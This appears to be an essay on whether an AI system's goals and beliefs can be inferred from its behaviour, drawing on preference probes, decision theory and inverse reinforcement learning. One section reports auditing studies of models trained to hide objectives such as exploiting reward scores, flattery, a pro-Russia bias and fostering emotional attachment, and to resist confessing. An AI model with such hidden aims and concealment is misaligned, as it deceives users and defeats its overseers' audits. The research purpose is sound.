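Gilg and colleagues looked for a shared bias among probes trained on different characters, and found instead that each probe was biased towards the character it had been trained on. This is limited evidence against the view, held by some people, that a single underlying agent with goals of its own plays all these characters. If one did, the probes might have shared a bias towards its preferences, but those preferences might also not show up in a linear probe for choices between tasks. The result still makes it harder to assume that there is a single set of preferences that a probe could identify as "the model's goal".

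Two other results from the same study matter for a search without labels. The preference probe also separated true statements from false ones on both models, even though its training had nothing to do with truth. A researcher who found such a signal with a consistency loss might not know whether to call it a belief or a desire. Several orthogonal directions also predicted the preferences about tasks like those in training, so Gilg and colleagues claim to have found a preference direction, not the only one.

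### Models with a planted objective

The most direct way to check a method for finding goals is to train a goal into a model and see whether someone who doesn't know the goal can recover it. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) did this with a model trained to exploit its reward scores and conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026).

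Sheshadri and colleagues turned this kind of exercise into a benchmark of 56 models, all made from Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and steering conversations so that users become emotionally attached. For each behaviour, they trained some models on example conversations and others on invented documents describing it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess.

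An automated investigator, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was hidden, succeeding if any guess was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation. The most effective addition was a tool that had another model write many opening passages for the target to continue, which raised the rate to 58.0%.

Tools that read or edit activations helped less. On the models easiest to investigate, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on the models trained more strongly against confessing, they did slightly worse than conversation alone. With one tool, which pushed activations in a direction associated with honesty, the success rate fell to 22.3%. The tool often made models admit to misbehaviour they didn't have, so the investigator followed false leads.

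None of the 13 set-ups included a probe trained for consistency. A researcher could try one on the model that favours Russia. She would score a list of geopolitical outcomes with a probe trained only on a ranking loss, and state which end of the ranking the model prefers before learning what was planted. She would also need to run PCA on the same activations, to see whether the ranking loss contributed anything, and repeat the search on the original Llama, because a ranking that was already there can't be the planted one.

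Success would still leave some doubt about whether the method can find goals that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training of this kind may leave unusually clear traces. Some of the behaviours are also hard to describe as goals, such as becoming peppier as a conversation goes on. A model can learn to flatter every user out of habit, as the loan-summarising model may have learned to write harshly, and a method that detected this flattery would have found a habit rather than a goal.

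A probe that worked for one planted goal might also fail for another. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to be sadistic, and a probe trained on the sadistic model's choices predicted its preferences with a correlation of 0.71. When they applied the probe from the ordinary assistant to the sadistic model, the correlation was −0.10. A researcher who had calibrated her probe only on the assistant would therefore have missed preferences that another probe could detect.

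## How strength of preference mixes belief with desire

Choices among gambles show how much an agent would risk to get a better outcome, which a ranking of outcomes doesn't. This is how the automated travel agent's choices placed Bangkok three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff in utility. That calculation assumed that the system values a gamble at the average utility of its prizes and believes the stated chances.

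### Gambles with known chances

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences fit the averaging assumption. They considered lotteries, which give each prize with a known probability. Preferences among lotteries must be complete and transitive, and must also satisfy two further axioms:

- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
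- **Independence:** if B is at least as good as A, then a lottery that gives B with probability p and otherwise C is at least as good as one that gives A with probability p and otherwise C.

They proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Expected utility is the average utility of a lottery's prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The utility function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

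Some people reject continuity on the grounds that they would never accept a chance of death, however small, for $10. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small chance of death.

Independence excludes a pattern of choices that many people find reasonable. The economist Maurice Allais described a version of it in 1953. Suppose someone draws one of 100 tickets at random:

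| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 and L3 to L4. If $0 has a utility of 0, preferring L2 to L1 requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u($2,500). Preferring L3 to L4 requires the opposite, so no utility function fits both choices. A common defence of these choices is that winning nothing is worse for someone who could have had $2,400 for certain. Treating winning nothing in that situation as a separate outcome removes the conflict, just as dividing "home" into two outcomes removed the circle in Maurice's preferences.

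If a system satisfies the axioms, a few measurements are enough to predict many of its other choices. Suppose the travel agent also considers Dublin, and is indifferent between Dublin and a lottery with a 0.4 chance of Cardiff and a 0.6 chance of Amsterdam. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Dublin has a utility of 0.4 and Bangkok 0.75. A coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam has an expected utility of 0.375, so the system should choose Dublin over the toss. A coin toss between Dublin and Cardiff has an expected utility of 0.7, so the system should choose Bangkok over that toss.

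A second system has the opposite tastes, with utilities of 1 for Amsterdam, 0.6 for Dublin, 0.25 for Bangkok and 0 for Cardiff. It is indifferent in exactly the same two cases. For example, it values the lottery that matches Bangkok at 3/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 1 = 0.25. But whenever the first system prefers one option, the second chooses the other.

Both systems satisfy the axioms, as would a system with any other four utilities. We can therefore use the axioms to measure whatever preferences we are given, but not to favour any of them. Transitivity alone left 24 possible rankings of four cities without ties, whereas there are infinitely many possible utility functions, even after fixing the zero and unit.

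### When the chances are the agent's own beliefs

Most decisions don't come with stated chances. If the travel agent books Cardiff for its sunshine, it may want sunshine a lot, or it may think sunshine there is very likely. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage set out conditions under which an agent's preferences determine both its beliefs and desires.

Savage separated states of the world, which the agent can't control, from outcomes, which she cares about. An act assigns an outcome to each state. Going for a walk without an umbrella, for instance, assigns a miserable walk to rain and a very comfortable one to dry weather. The expected utility of an act is

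U(act) = the sum, over all states s, of P(s) × u(the outcome of the act in s)

According to Savage's theorem, if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, then exactly one probability function P, combined with a utility function u, represents her as maximising expected utility. u is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

We can infer a person's beliefs from the bets she prefers. Suppose she can choose between winning a prize if a coin lands heads and winning the same prize if it lands tails. If she prefers to bet on heads, she presumably thinks heads is more likely. This inference assumes that the prize is worth as much to her after heads as after tails.

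Savage's axiom of state neutrality supplies part of that assumption. It requires an agent who prefers one outcome to another to keep that preference when she learns which state is actual. Someone who prefers lemonade on hot days and cocoa on cold ones violates it. We can fix this by including the weather in the outcomes, as in "lemonade in hot weather". But Savage's theorem requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including one that produces "lemonade in hot weather" when the weather is cold. It is hard to see how anyone could have a preference about such an assignment.

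Without a fixed value for the prize, bets don't determine beliefs. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a prize if E happens and the same prize if E doesn't happen, and that winning nothing has a utility of 0. At least two explanations fit:

| | P(E) | Prize in E | P(not-E) | Prize in not-E | Value of each bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal utilities | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Prize worth half as much in E | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

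Suppose the prize is $100 and E is the event that prices double. An agent who thinks E has a probability of 2/3 might still be indifferent between the bets, because $100 would buy half as much if prices doubled. Economists call utilities like hers state-dependent. In general, multiplying a state's probability by any positive number and dividing all the utilities in that state by the same number leaves the ranking of acts unchanged, even after the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

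This agent satisfies state neutrality because she prefers $100 to nothing whether or not prices double. The axiom only requires her ranking of outcomes to stay the same. To infer her beliefs, we must also assume that she prefers $100 to nothing by the same amount in both states. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, note that an agent can meet all the conditions of a representation theorem, maximise expected utility, and still have different beliefs from those the theorem assigns, because her utilities are state-dependent. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, develop a version of Savage's theory that allows such utilities, but it does not yield unique probabilities, so they use a separate economic argument to select one set.

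A researcher could offer groceries instead of money. The agent would rather win a basket of groceries if prices double than if they don't, because she thinks they probably will. If the researcher assumes that the basket always has the same value, he infers that P(E) is 2/3. If he assumes instead that $100 always has the same value, he infers that P(E) is 1/2 and that groceries are worth twice as much to her when prices double. Both accounts fit all her choices, so he has to decide what counts as the same prize.

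Savage's framework also requires states that don't depend on what the agent does. A smoker deciding whether to quit cares how long she will live, but her lifespan can't serve as the state because smoking affects it. The state could instead be her body's susceptibility to smoke. But an observer must already know some of her beliefs to know which states she considers independent of her smoking.

### One ranking, many beliefs

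Richard Jeffrey's theory of desirability avoids these requirements. It has no constant prizes, and acts are propositions that the agent can make true. *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (Bolker, 1967) discusses when probabilities and desirabilities can represent an agent's preferences, and how far those preferences determine them. Preferences usually determine much less in Jeffrey's theory than in Savage's.

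The transformation that shows this is short. Set the desirability of a tautology at 0 and choose a number c. Then, for every proposition X that the agent considers possible, let

new P(X) = P(X) × [1 + c × Des(X)]

new Des(X) = Des(X) / [1 + c × Des(X)]

The number c must be close enough to 0 to keep 1 + c × Des(X) positive for every X. Take the job applicant who gave an offer a probability of 0.2 and a desirability of 8, and whose desirability for rejection was −2. With c = 0.1, the calculation is:

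- new P(offer) = 0.2 × (1 + 0.8) = 0.36
- new Des(offer) = 8/1.8 ≈ 4.44
- new P(no offer) = 0.8 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64
- new Des(no offer) = −2/0.8 = −2.5

The probabilities still sum to 1, and an offer is still better than rejection. The product of probability and desirability is also unchanged, at 0.36 × 4.44 ≈ 1.6 for an offer and 0.64 × (−2.5) = −1.6 for rejection. The averaging equation still holds because, for incompatible propositions, it amounts to adding their probabilities and adding these products.

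The rest of the ranking survives too, because x/(1 + cx) increases with x wherever 1 + cx is positive. In the earlier example, the applicant's best possible world had a value of 9 and her worst a value of −3, so c can be anything between −1/9 and 1/3. Here are four of the possible descriptions of her:

| c | P(offer) | Des(offer) | P(no offer) | Des(no offer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.04 | 40 | 0.96 | −1.67 |
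| 0 | 0.2 | 8 | 0.8 | −2 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 4.44 | 0.64 | −2.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 2.35 | 0.32 | −5 |

With c = −0.1, she has almost no hope of an offer but would be overjoyed to get one, while with c = 0.3, she expects an offer and dreads rejection. The two descriptions differ even on which result she thinks is more likely. If her desirabilities had neither an upper nor a lower limit, c would have to be 0, because any other value would keep some of the new probabilities from being positive.

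The transformation never reverses a preference, so all four descriptions agree that she wants the job. Someone who only wanted to predict how she ranks propositions could use any of them. A friend who wanted to reassure her would need to know whether she overestimates the chance of rejection or simply dreads it, because correcting her estimate might help in the first case but not in the second. A developer who wanted to change an AI system's behaviour would likewise need to know whether to correct its beliefs or its goals.

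*The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* (1997) treats this lack of uniqueness as a precise statement of an old problem, that observed behaviour doesn't settle what an agent believes and desires. The philosopher James Joyce thinks Jeffrey's theory is right not to derive unique beliefs from preferences alone. He also describes how to get unique beliefs by adding the agent's judgements about which propositions are more likely. If the applicant thinks an offer is less likely than rejection, then c must be below 0.1875, which excludes the last row of the table. A complete ranking of propositions by likelihood would determine the probabilities exactly. Richard Bradley instead obtains uniqueness by extending the agent's preferences to conditional propositions of the form "if A, then B".

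Joyce's approach seems more practical for an AI system. A researcher can ask the system which of two events is more likely and compare many of its answers with what happens. But this evidence about belief comes from outside the preference ranking, and it helps only if the answers reflect the beliefs that guide the system's choices.

### Other formulas for the same choices

So far, every description has assumed that the agent maximises expected utility or desirability. Without that assumption, many more descriptions fit the same preferences. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, points out that preferences that fit probabilistic beliefs also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability.

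Meacham and Weisberg give an example. Replace each probability p below 1 with

f(p) = 1/(1 − p) − 2

Replacing each probability p with a degree of belief b = 1/(1 − p) − 2 turns 0.2 into −0.75, 0.5 into 0, and 0.8 into 3. The new numbers can be negative and have no upper limit, but they rank propositions in the same order of likelihood. An agent with these degrees of belief could still make the same choices by weighting each utility by 1 − 1/(b + 2), which converts b back to p. For b = 3, the weight is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

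*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* examines when two representations, such as p and f(p), describe different minds and when they differ only in notation, like Fahrenheit and Celsius. Zynda proposes that only what all such representations share is real. On his view, an agent can think that A is more likely than B, but there is no fact about how much more likely. Meacham and Weisberg reply that the size of the difference helps to explain behaviour. People bet without hesitation on 2 + 2 = 4 over a wild conspiracy theory, but would have to think before choosing between two conspiracy theories.

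Meacham and Weisberg also object, more basically, that something can fit a psychological description without having that psychology. A bank machine behaves like a tireless human teller, but isn't one. If Sherlock Holmes acquired Moriarty's beliefs and desires but somehow kept his own preferences, a representation theorem would assign him the same probabilities and utilities as before, which would misdescribe his new beliefs and desires.

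The usual reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* endorses, is an inference to the best explanation. If someone chooses exactly as an agent who weighs desires by beliefs would, the best explanation is probably that she weighs them that way. This is a good reason to prefer p to f(p) with its odd weighting rule. But it doesn't help us choose among the four descriptions of the job applicant, because they all use the same formula and explain her preferences equally well.

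The reply also depends on how well expected utility theory fits the agent's choices. Meacham and Weisberg cite evidence that people often depart from the theory, and that rival theories predict their choices better. In one of their examples, many people would drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not on a $2,295 computer. We could save the theory by counting the pleasure of a bargain as part of utility, but if utility includes every impulse and habit that affects a choice, it no longer measures what the agent is trying to achieve. A language model's habit of picking the option listed first would then count as one of its goals.

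### Testing for beliefs with stated payoffs

An explanation in terms of beliefs is more convincing if it predicts choices that nobody used to construct it. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran this kind of test on nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They used 500 cases in each of three areas:

- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease
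- whether a player in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, is a werewolf
- which of two conditions in a social science experiment produces a higher average response

For each case, they asked a model 16 separate questions. One asked for a numerical probability, two asked for a rough likelihood, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of the decisions came with instructions or payoffs, in three equivalent forms:

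- Act if the probability is at least 1/(r + 1).
- Accept or decline a bet that wins r points if the event is true and loses 1 point if it is false.
- Decide, given that a missed case costs r times as much as a false alarm.

With r = 9, for example, a bet on an event with probability p is worth 9p − (1 − p) points, which is positive when p is above 10%. A missed case is also nine times as bad as a false alarm, so acting is better above the same 10% threshold. The other values of r were 2, 4 and 19, which give thresholds of about 33%, 20% and 5%.

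Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. They interpreted z as the model's degree of belief. For each decision, they fitted the formula

log-odds of acting = α + β × (log-odds of z)

where the log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Each decision has its own α and β, and β must be positive, so a higher z always makes action more likely. After fitting the formulas on some cases, they estimated z for new cases from one group of answers and predicted the others.

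This worked well for the most capable models. The predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time (chance would give 50%) and explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The weaker models were much less predictable. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one made almost no difference, so there was no sign that a second belief or disposition was affecting the answers. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

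These beliefs weren't entirely stable. With two of the models, the researchers sampled several lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each one. Typically, about half the variation in the answers for a case came from which line of reasoning the model had followed. A belief inferred from one conversation may therefore be a poor guide to the same model's choices in another.

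The researchers fixed the payoffs, but the formula they used to recover beliefs in the main analysis doesn't include the payoffs or the instructed thresholds. The scale of z comes from the assumption that the model's stated probability equals z on average.

Without that assumption, the decisions would not determine the scale of the log-odds. If we double the log-odds of every z and halve every β, the formula predicts the same decisions, but a belief of 0.2 becomes about 0.06. The decisions would still show how the model ranks patients by probability of illness, but not the probabilities it assigns.

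In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder predicted decisions in a form or subject area left out of the fitting. In this test, the formula includes the payoffs, because they replaced the separate α and β for each decision with shared values and measured z relative to the threshold that the payoffs imply. Predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models but got much worse for weaker ones. So the capable models seem to respond to the stated payoffs roughly as an expected-utility maximiser would.

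The researchers also measured how closely three of the models followed the thresholds in their instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra followed them most closely. Weaker models used different thresholds for equivalent questions and often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to act in the other two forms of the question.

That reluctance to bet could come from beliefs or desires. Suppose a model accepts a bet that wins 2 points or loses 1 only when it states at least a 50% probability of winning, although the payoffs imply a threshold of 33%. It may believe what it states and weigh a lost point twice as heavily as a gained one. Or it may weigh gains and losses equally and state 50% when the belief that guides its choice is only 33%. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that risk aversion could explain the difference. Stating payoffs in points tells the model what to value, but a researcher must still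 assume that it values points that way.

Fixing the payoffs could thus make it possible to infer the model's beliefs from its decisions, provided it adopts those payoffs for the task. But this would not show what the model values when nobody has given it payoffs. The remaining decision, whether to screen a patient without further instructions, is more useful for studying those values. If the model recommends screening whenever its stated probability is above 10%, it acts as if missing a case were nine times as bad as screening a healthy patient. If it believed the probability was 20% when it stated 10%, the ratio would be only four. Even a correct ratio might reflect medical guidelines the model has learned about rather than any concern of its own for the patient.

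## Why behaviour does not single out one goal

Suppose a researcher knows what an AI system believes and can watch it act for as long as she likes. Even if she assumes that the system always does what is best by its own standards, its behaviour will fit many goals. Without that assumption, its behaviour will fit every goal.

### Purchases and utility functions

Economists have long tried to infer people's preferences from their purchases. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she finds the first at least as good. If the other basket was cheaper, economists infer that she strictly prefers the one she bought, because she could have bought the cheaper one and something extra. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases fits a utility function in which more is always better if and only if these revealed preferences contain no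 cycle that includes a strict preference.

Suppose the automated travel agent has a budget of 6 to spend on hotel nights and restaurant meals, and buys the following:

| | Price of a night | Price of a meal | Purchase | Cost | Cost of the other purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 2 | 4 nights, 1 meal | 6 | 9 |
| Autumn | 2 | 1 | 1 night, 4 meals | 6 | 9 |

It could never afford the other basket, so its purchases reveal no preference between the two and there is no cycle. If it had instead bought the autumn basket in spring and the spring basket in autumn, it would have paid 9 each time when the alternative cost 6. That would be a cycle, and no utility function of Afriat's kind would fit it. (Counting a meal in spring and a meal in autumn as different goods would remove the cycle, just as redescribing the outcomes did for Maurice.)

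The purchases in the table fit a whole family of utility functions. For N nights and M meals, let the utility be the smaller of

N + 2M − 6 and 2N + M − 6 + c

where c can be any number from −3 to 3. In spring, N + 2M can't exceed 6 for any basket that the system can afford, so no affordable basket has a utility above 0, which is the utility of the one it bought. In autumn, 2N + M can't exceed 6, so no affordable basket has a utility above c, which again is what it got. If c is 1, the system likes the autumn basket better, and if c is −1, it likes the spring basket better. More purchases at other prices could narrow this down, but a finite list would still leave some choice.

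Even this depends on assuming that more is better. Without that assumption, a utility function that gives every basket the same value would fit any purchases, including the ones that form a cycle.

### Rewards that make no difference

An AI system that acts over many steps is better described by a reward function than by a utility for each purchase. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount rate γ of 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two.

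*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. These always include the function that gives zero reward for everything. Every policy is optimal under that function, because no change in behaviour can increase the reward.

Early IRL methods ruled out a reward of zero by looking for a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This assumes that the agent has strong reasons for what it does, so these methods would attribute strong preferences to an agent whose preferences are weak.

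Zero is easy to recognise as a bad answer. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, described a family of changes to the reward that are harder to spot. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, called its potential, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s' to

R' = R + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

This is called potential shaping. For example, suppose a robot can be in a corridor or at a charging dock, and its original reward R is always 0. Here γ is 0.9, and the potential is 0 in the corridor and 10 at the dock.

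| Step | New reward |
|---|---|
| Stay in the corridor | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Go from the corridor to the dock | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Stay at the dock | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 |
| Go from the dock to the corridor | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 |

The robot has no reason to prefer going to the dock over staying in the corridor, even though this table makes it look keen to reach the dock. Staying in the corridor gives a total of 0, and so do both plans that involve the dock. If the robot goes to the dock and stays, it gains 9 and then loses 1 at every later step. Discounted, those losses come to 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9, so the total is 9 − 9 = 0. If it goes to the dock and comes straight back, the total is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0.

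The same cancellation happens with any potential and any original reward. The agent gains potential when it enters a state and loses that potential again when it takes its next step. Over a whole lifetime, only −Φ(starting state) is left, and the agent can't affect where it started. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward can alter which policy is best, except multiplying it by a positive number.

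### What more observation adds

How much a policy reveals about an agent's goals depends on how the agent chooses its actions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works this out for several standard models of choice, assuming the observer has unlimited data.

An agent that always takes a best action reveals only which actions are best, not whether the others are slightly worse or terrible. A Boltzmann-rational agent reveals more because it sometimes makes mistakes, and worse mistakes are rarer. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × value), where β measures how reliably it picks the better option. If β is 1 and there are two actions, it chooses the better one 73% of the time when the difference in value is 1, and 88% of the time when the difference is 2. An observer who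 knows β can therefore work out how much better one action is than another. If she doesn't know β, she can't determine the scale of the rewards, because doubling β and halving every reward gives the same percentages.

Even with β known, behaviour does not reveal two kinds of change to the rewards. One is potential shaping, and the other moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose the robot can take a shortcut that leads to the library or the kitchen with equal probability, or a longer route worth 4.5. The rewards for reaching the library and the kitchen could be 4 and 6, or 10 and 0. The shortcut is worth 5 on average in both cases, so the robot behaves the same way.

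The difference matters when the robot moves to a building where the shortcut leads to the library 90% of the time. With rewards of 4 and 6, the shortcut is now worth 4.2 and the robot should take the longer route. With rewards of 10 and 0, it is worth 9 and the robot should take the shortcut. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that if the probabilities of an action's outcomes differ between the old environment and the new one, then for any average reward we choose, some reward function fits all the old behaviour and gives the action that average in the new environment. Their proof relies on letting the reward depend on where a step leads, as it does here.

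Watching the robot in both buildings would help a lot. If the observer could infer that the shortcut is worth 5 in the first building and 4.2 in the second, she could solve two equations for the two unknown rewards and get 4 for the library and 6 for the kitchen. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showing that an observer who sees an agent's optimal policy under every possible set of environmental dynamics can determine its reward function except for an added constant and a positive multiple.

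Behaviour can't single out one reward function when rewards depend on where each step leads, because potential shaping changes the rewards without changing the best policy in any environment with the same discount rate. The remaining ambiguity is mostly harmless for the same reason. A researcher can also run copies of an AI system in thousands of simulated environments, which nobody can do with a person. If she knows the system is rational, its behaviour could therefore in principle reveal almost everything about its goal that affects what it does.

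Collecting more examples from one environment is less useful. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies reward functions that are weighted sums of known features, and proves that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations. The error measure gives more weight to differences that demonstrations can reveal, so a small error doesn't mean that the ambiguity has gone. The guarantees also cover cases where no reward function in the class explains the demonstrations. The method then approaches the best-fitting one, which may not be the agent's goal.

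### Agents that don't plan well

These results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate think that no simple model will fully capture how people do this. Their 2025 paper, *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, gives an example of what can go wrong.

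An agent can buy a gym membership (a reward of −1) or go home (0). If it buys the membership, it can exercise (−16) and then get the benefits (30), or go home. The agent divides a reward that is t steps away by 1 + t, which is a form of hyperbolic discounting. Hyperbolic discounting fits human behaviour better than multiplying by a fixed γ at each step. At the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the agent buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it goes home.

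An observer who assumes a fixed γ would see an agent pay for a membership and leave without using it, and have to conclude that the agent doesn't mind paying for nothing. If the agent had foreseen its change of mind, it would never have bought the membership, and the observer would have concluded that exercise wasn't worth the effort to the agent. Knowing how the agent discounts doesn't fully solve the problem. Skalse and Abate prove that for agents like this, behaviour doesn't reveal enough about the reward function to work out which policy would be best for them.

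Armstrong and Mindermann drop all assumptions about how the agent plans. They define a planner p as any function that takes a reward function R and returns the agent's policy, p(R). The planner includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. They also suppose that the observer knows the agent's complete policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise, so the observer would learn nothing new by watching it for longer.

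Her task is to split the policy into a planner and a reward function. Suppose the travel agent books Cardiff for every customer. Here are five ways to explain that:

| Explanation | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| It wants to book Cardiff | R, highest for Cardiff | p, which picks what R rates highest |
| It has no goal | 0 for everything | Produces this policy whatever the reward |
| It wants to do exactly what it does | 1 for the action its policy selects, 0 for any other | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
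| It wants not to do what it does | −1 for the action its policy selects, 0 for any other | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| It wants to avoid Cardiff | −R | −p, which picks what −R rates lowest |

The middle three are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs, which anyone can construct for any policy. The last pair is the first with both the planner and the reward negated. Armstrong and Mindermann define the planner −p by −p(R) = p(−R), so giving it −R returns the original policy, p(R). Reversing every desirability also satisfied Jeffrey's negation rule, but here the reversed goal fits a complete record of the system's behaviour.

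The argument does not depend on these five explanations. For any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed policy. Assuming a perfectly rational planner rules out the two explanations in which the system picks the lowest-reward actions. But a reward of zero and a reward for doing whatever the policy selects both remain possible, because the observed policy is optimal for each.

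Helping the agent requires choosing between these explanations, even though predicting its behaviour doesn't. Suppose another agent has to book a holiday on the travel agent's behalf, and the destinations' rewards lie between −1 and 1. Regret is the difference between the best reward available and the one obtained, so the worst possible regret is 2. The helper could incur this regret by booking Cardiff, since Cardiff may be worth −1 and Amsterdam 1, or by booking Amsterdam, since the values may be reversed. Choosing between them by tossing a coin reduces the worst average regret to 1, and no other policy does better.

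Armstrong and Mindermann take the general result from work by Everitt and colleagues. Whatever policy the helper follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the worst regret any policy could have. The helper can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the behaviour.

### Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

Scientists often prefer the simplest of the theories that fit the same data. By Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, "the travel agent wants to book Cardiff" only sounds simpler than "it wants to avoid Cardiff and always does the opposite of what it wants". They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

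The degenerate pairs are about as simple as any explanation can be. Take the shortest program that generates a planner and a reward function for the observed policy. Adding an instruction to run the planner on the reward function gives a program for the policy itself, and a few more lines turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. If the original program is a million bits long and the additions take 200 bits in total, no degenerate pair needs more than 1,000,200 bits.

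Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that an explanation people would find reasonable is much longer, because it has to separate preferences from mistakes. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers. A reasonable explanation has to treat this shift as a bias and specify how big it is for each product, since it seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. None of the degenerate pairs contains such information. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and a person's judgement sometimes changes after they hear an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

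This second part is a conjecture, as they acknowledge, and it has a gap because a reasonable explanation could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If a person has a planner and a reward function, the shortest program for her policy might work by running them. The degenerate pairs, built from that program, would then be slightly longer. A similar argument could be made about physics. We could replace the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe with an empty initial state and one "law" that lists every event. A program could produce the list by running the real laws, so this theory would be nearly as short as the true one, but few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

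Small differences in length can greatly change how probable a theory is. A common way of turning complexity into probability halves a theory's probability for every additional bit, so a theory 10 bits longer is about a thousand times less likely. If the true theory were the shortest, simplicity might therefore identify it after all.

But small differences in length depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their result fails in a language that encodes the reasonable explanation as the single symbol "0" and makes all the others extremely long. For any two languages, the lengths differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. They therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as adding a minus sign or finding a maximum take little code, though there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

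This dependence weakens their case against simplicity in general, but it strengthens the case that simplicity can't be used to detect a reversed goal. The explanation in which the system maximises R will be a few bits shorter in a language with a built-in command for finding the largest number, while the one in which it minimises −R will be shorter in a language that only has a command for finding the smallest. If we preferred the shorter program, our choice between a goal and its opposite would depend on which command the language includes, which has nothing to do with the system.

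Other measures of simplicity don't avoid the problem. If we also penalise explanations that take a long time to compute, the explanation with no goal still does well, because its planner only has to run the policy. If we limit the complexity of the reward function, a reward of zero is as simple as possible. If we limit the complexity of the planner, picking the highest immediate reward is about the simplest way to plan. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but an explanation could still use no goal in some states and the reward for following the policy in others, dividing the complexity between planner and reward function in any proportion.

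### A few labels

In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) says that people tend to wrongly read the result either as irrelevant or as a reason to doubt that we can know anything about preferences. In his view, observers need "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about preferences, beliefs or biases that they can't derive entirely from behaviour. Examples are that people are at least weakly rational and that a particular case of anchoring (being swayed by an irrelevant number) is a bias.

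In his optimistic scenario, a few labelled cases are enough. An algorithm with a rough model of what a preference is could learn much more from psychology papers and novels by treating them as information about preferences. Without the labels, the fact that a person wrote a certain sentence would only be more behaviour to explain.

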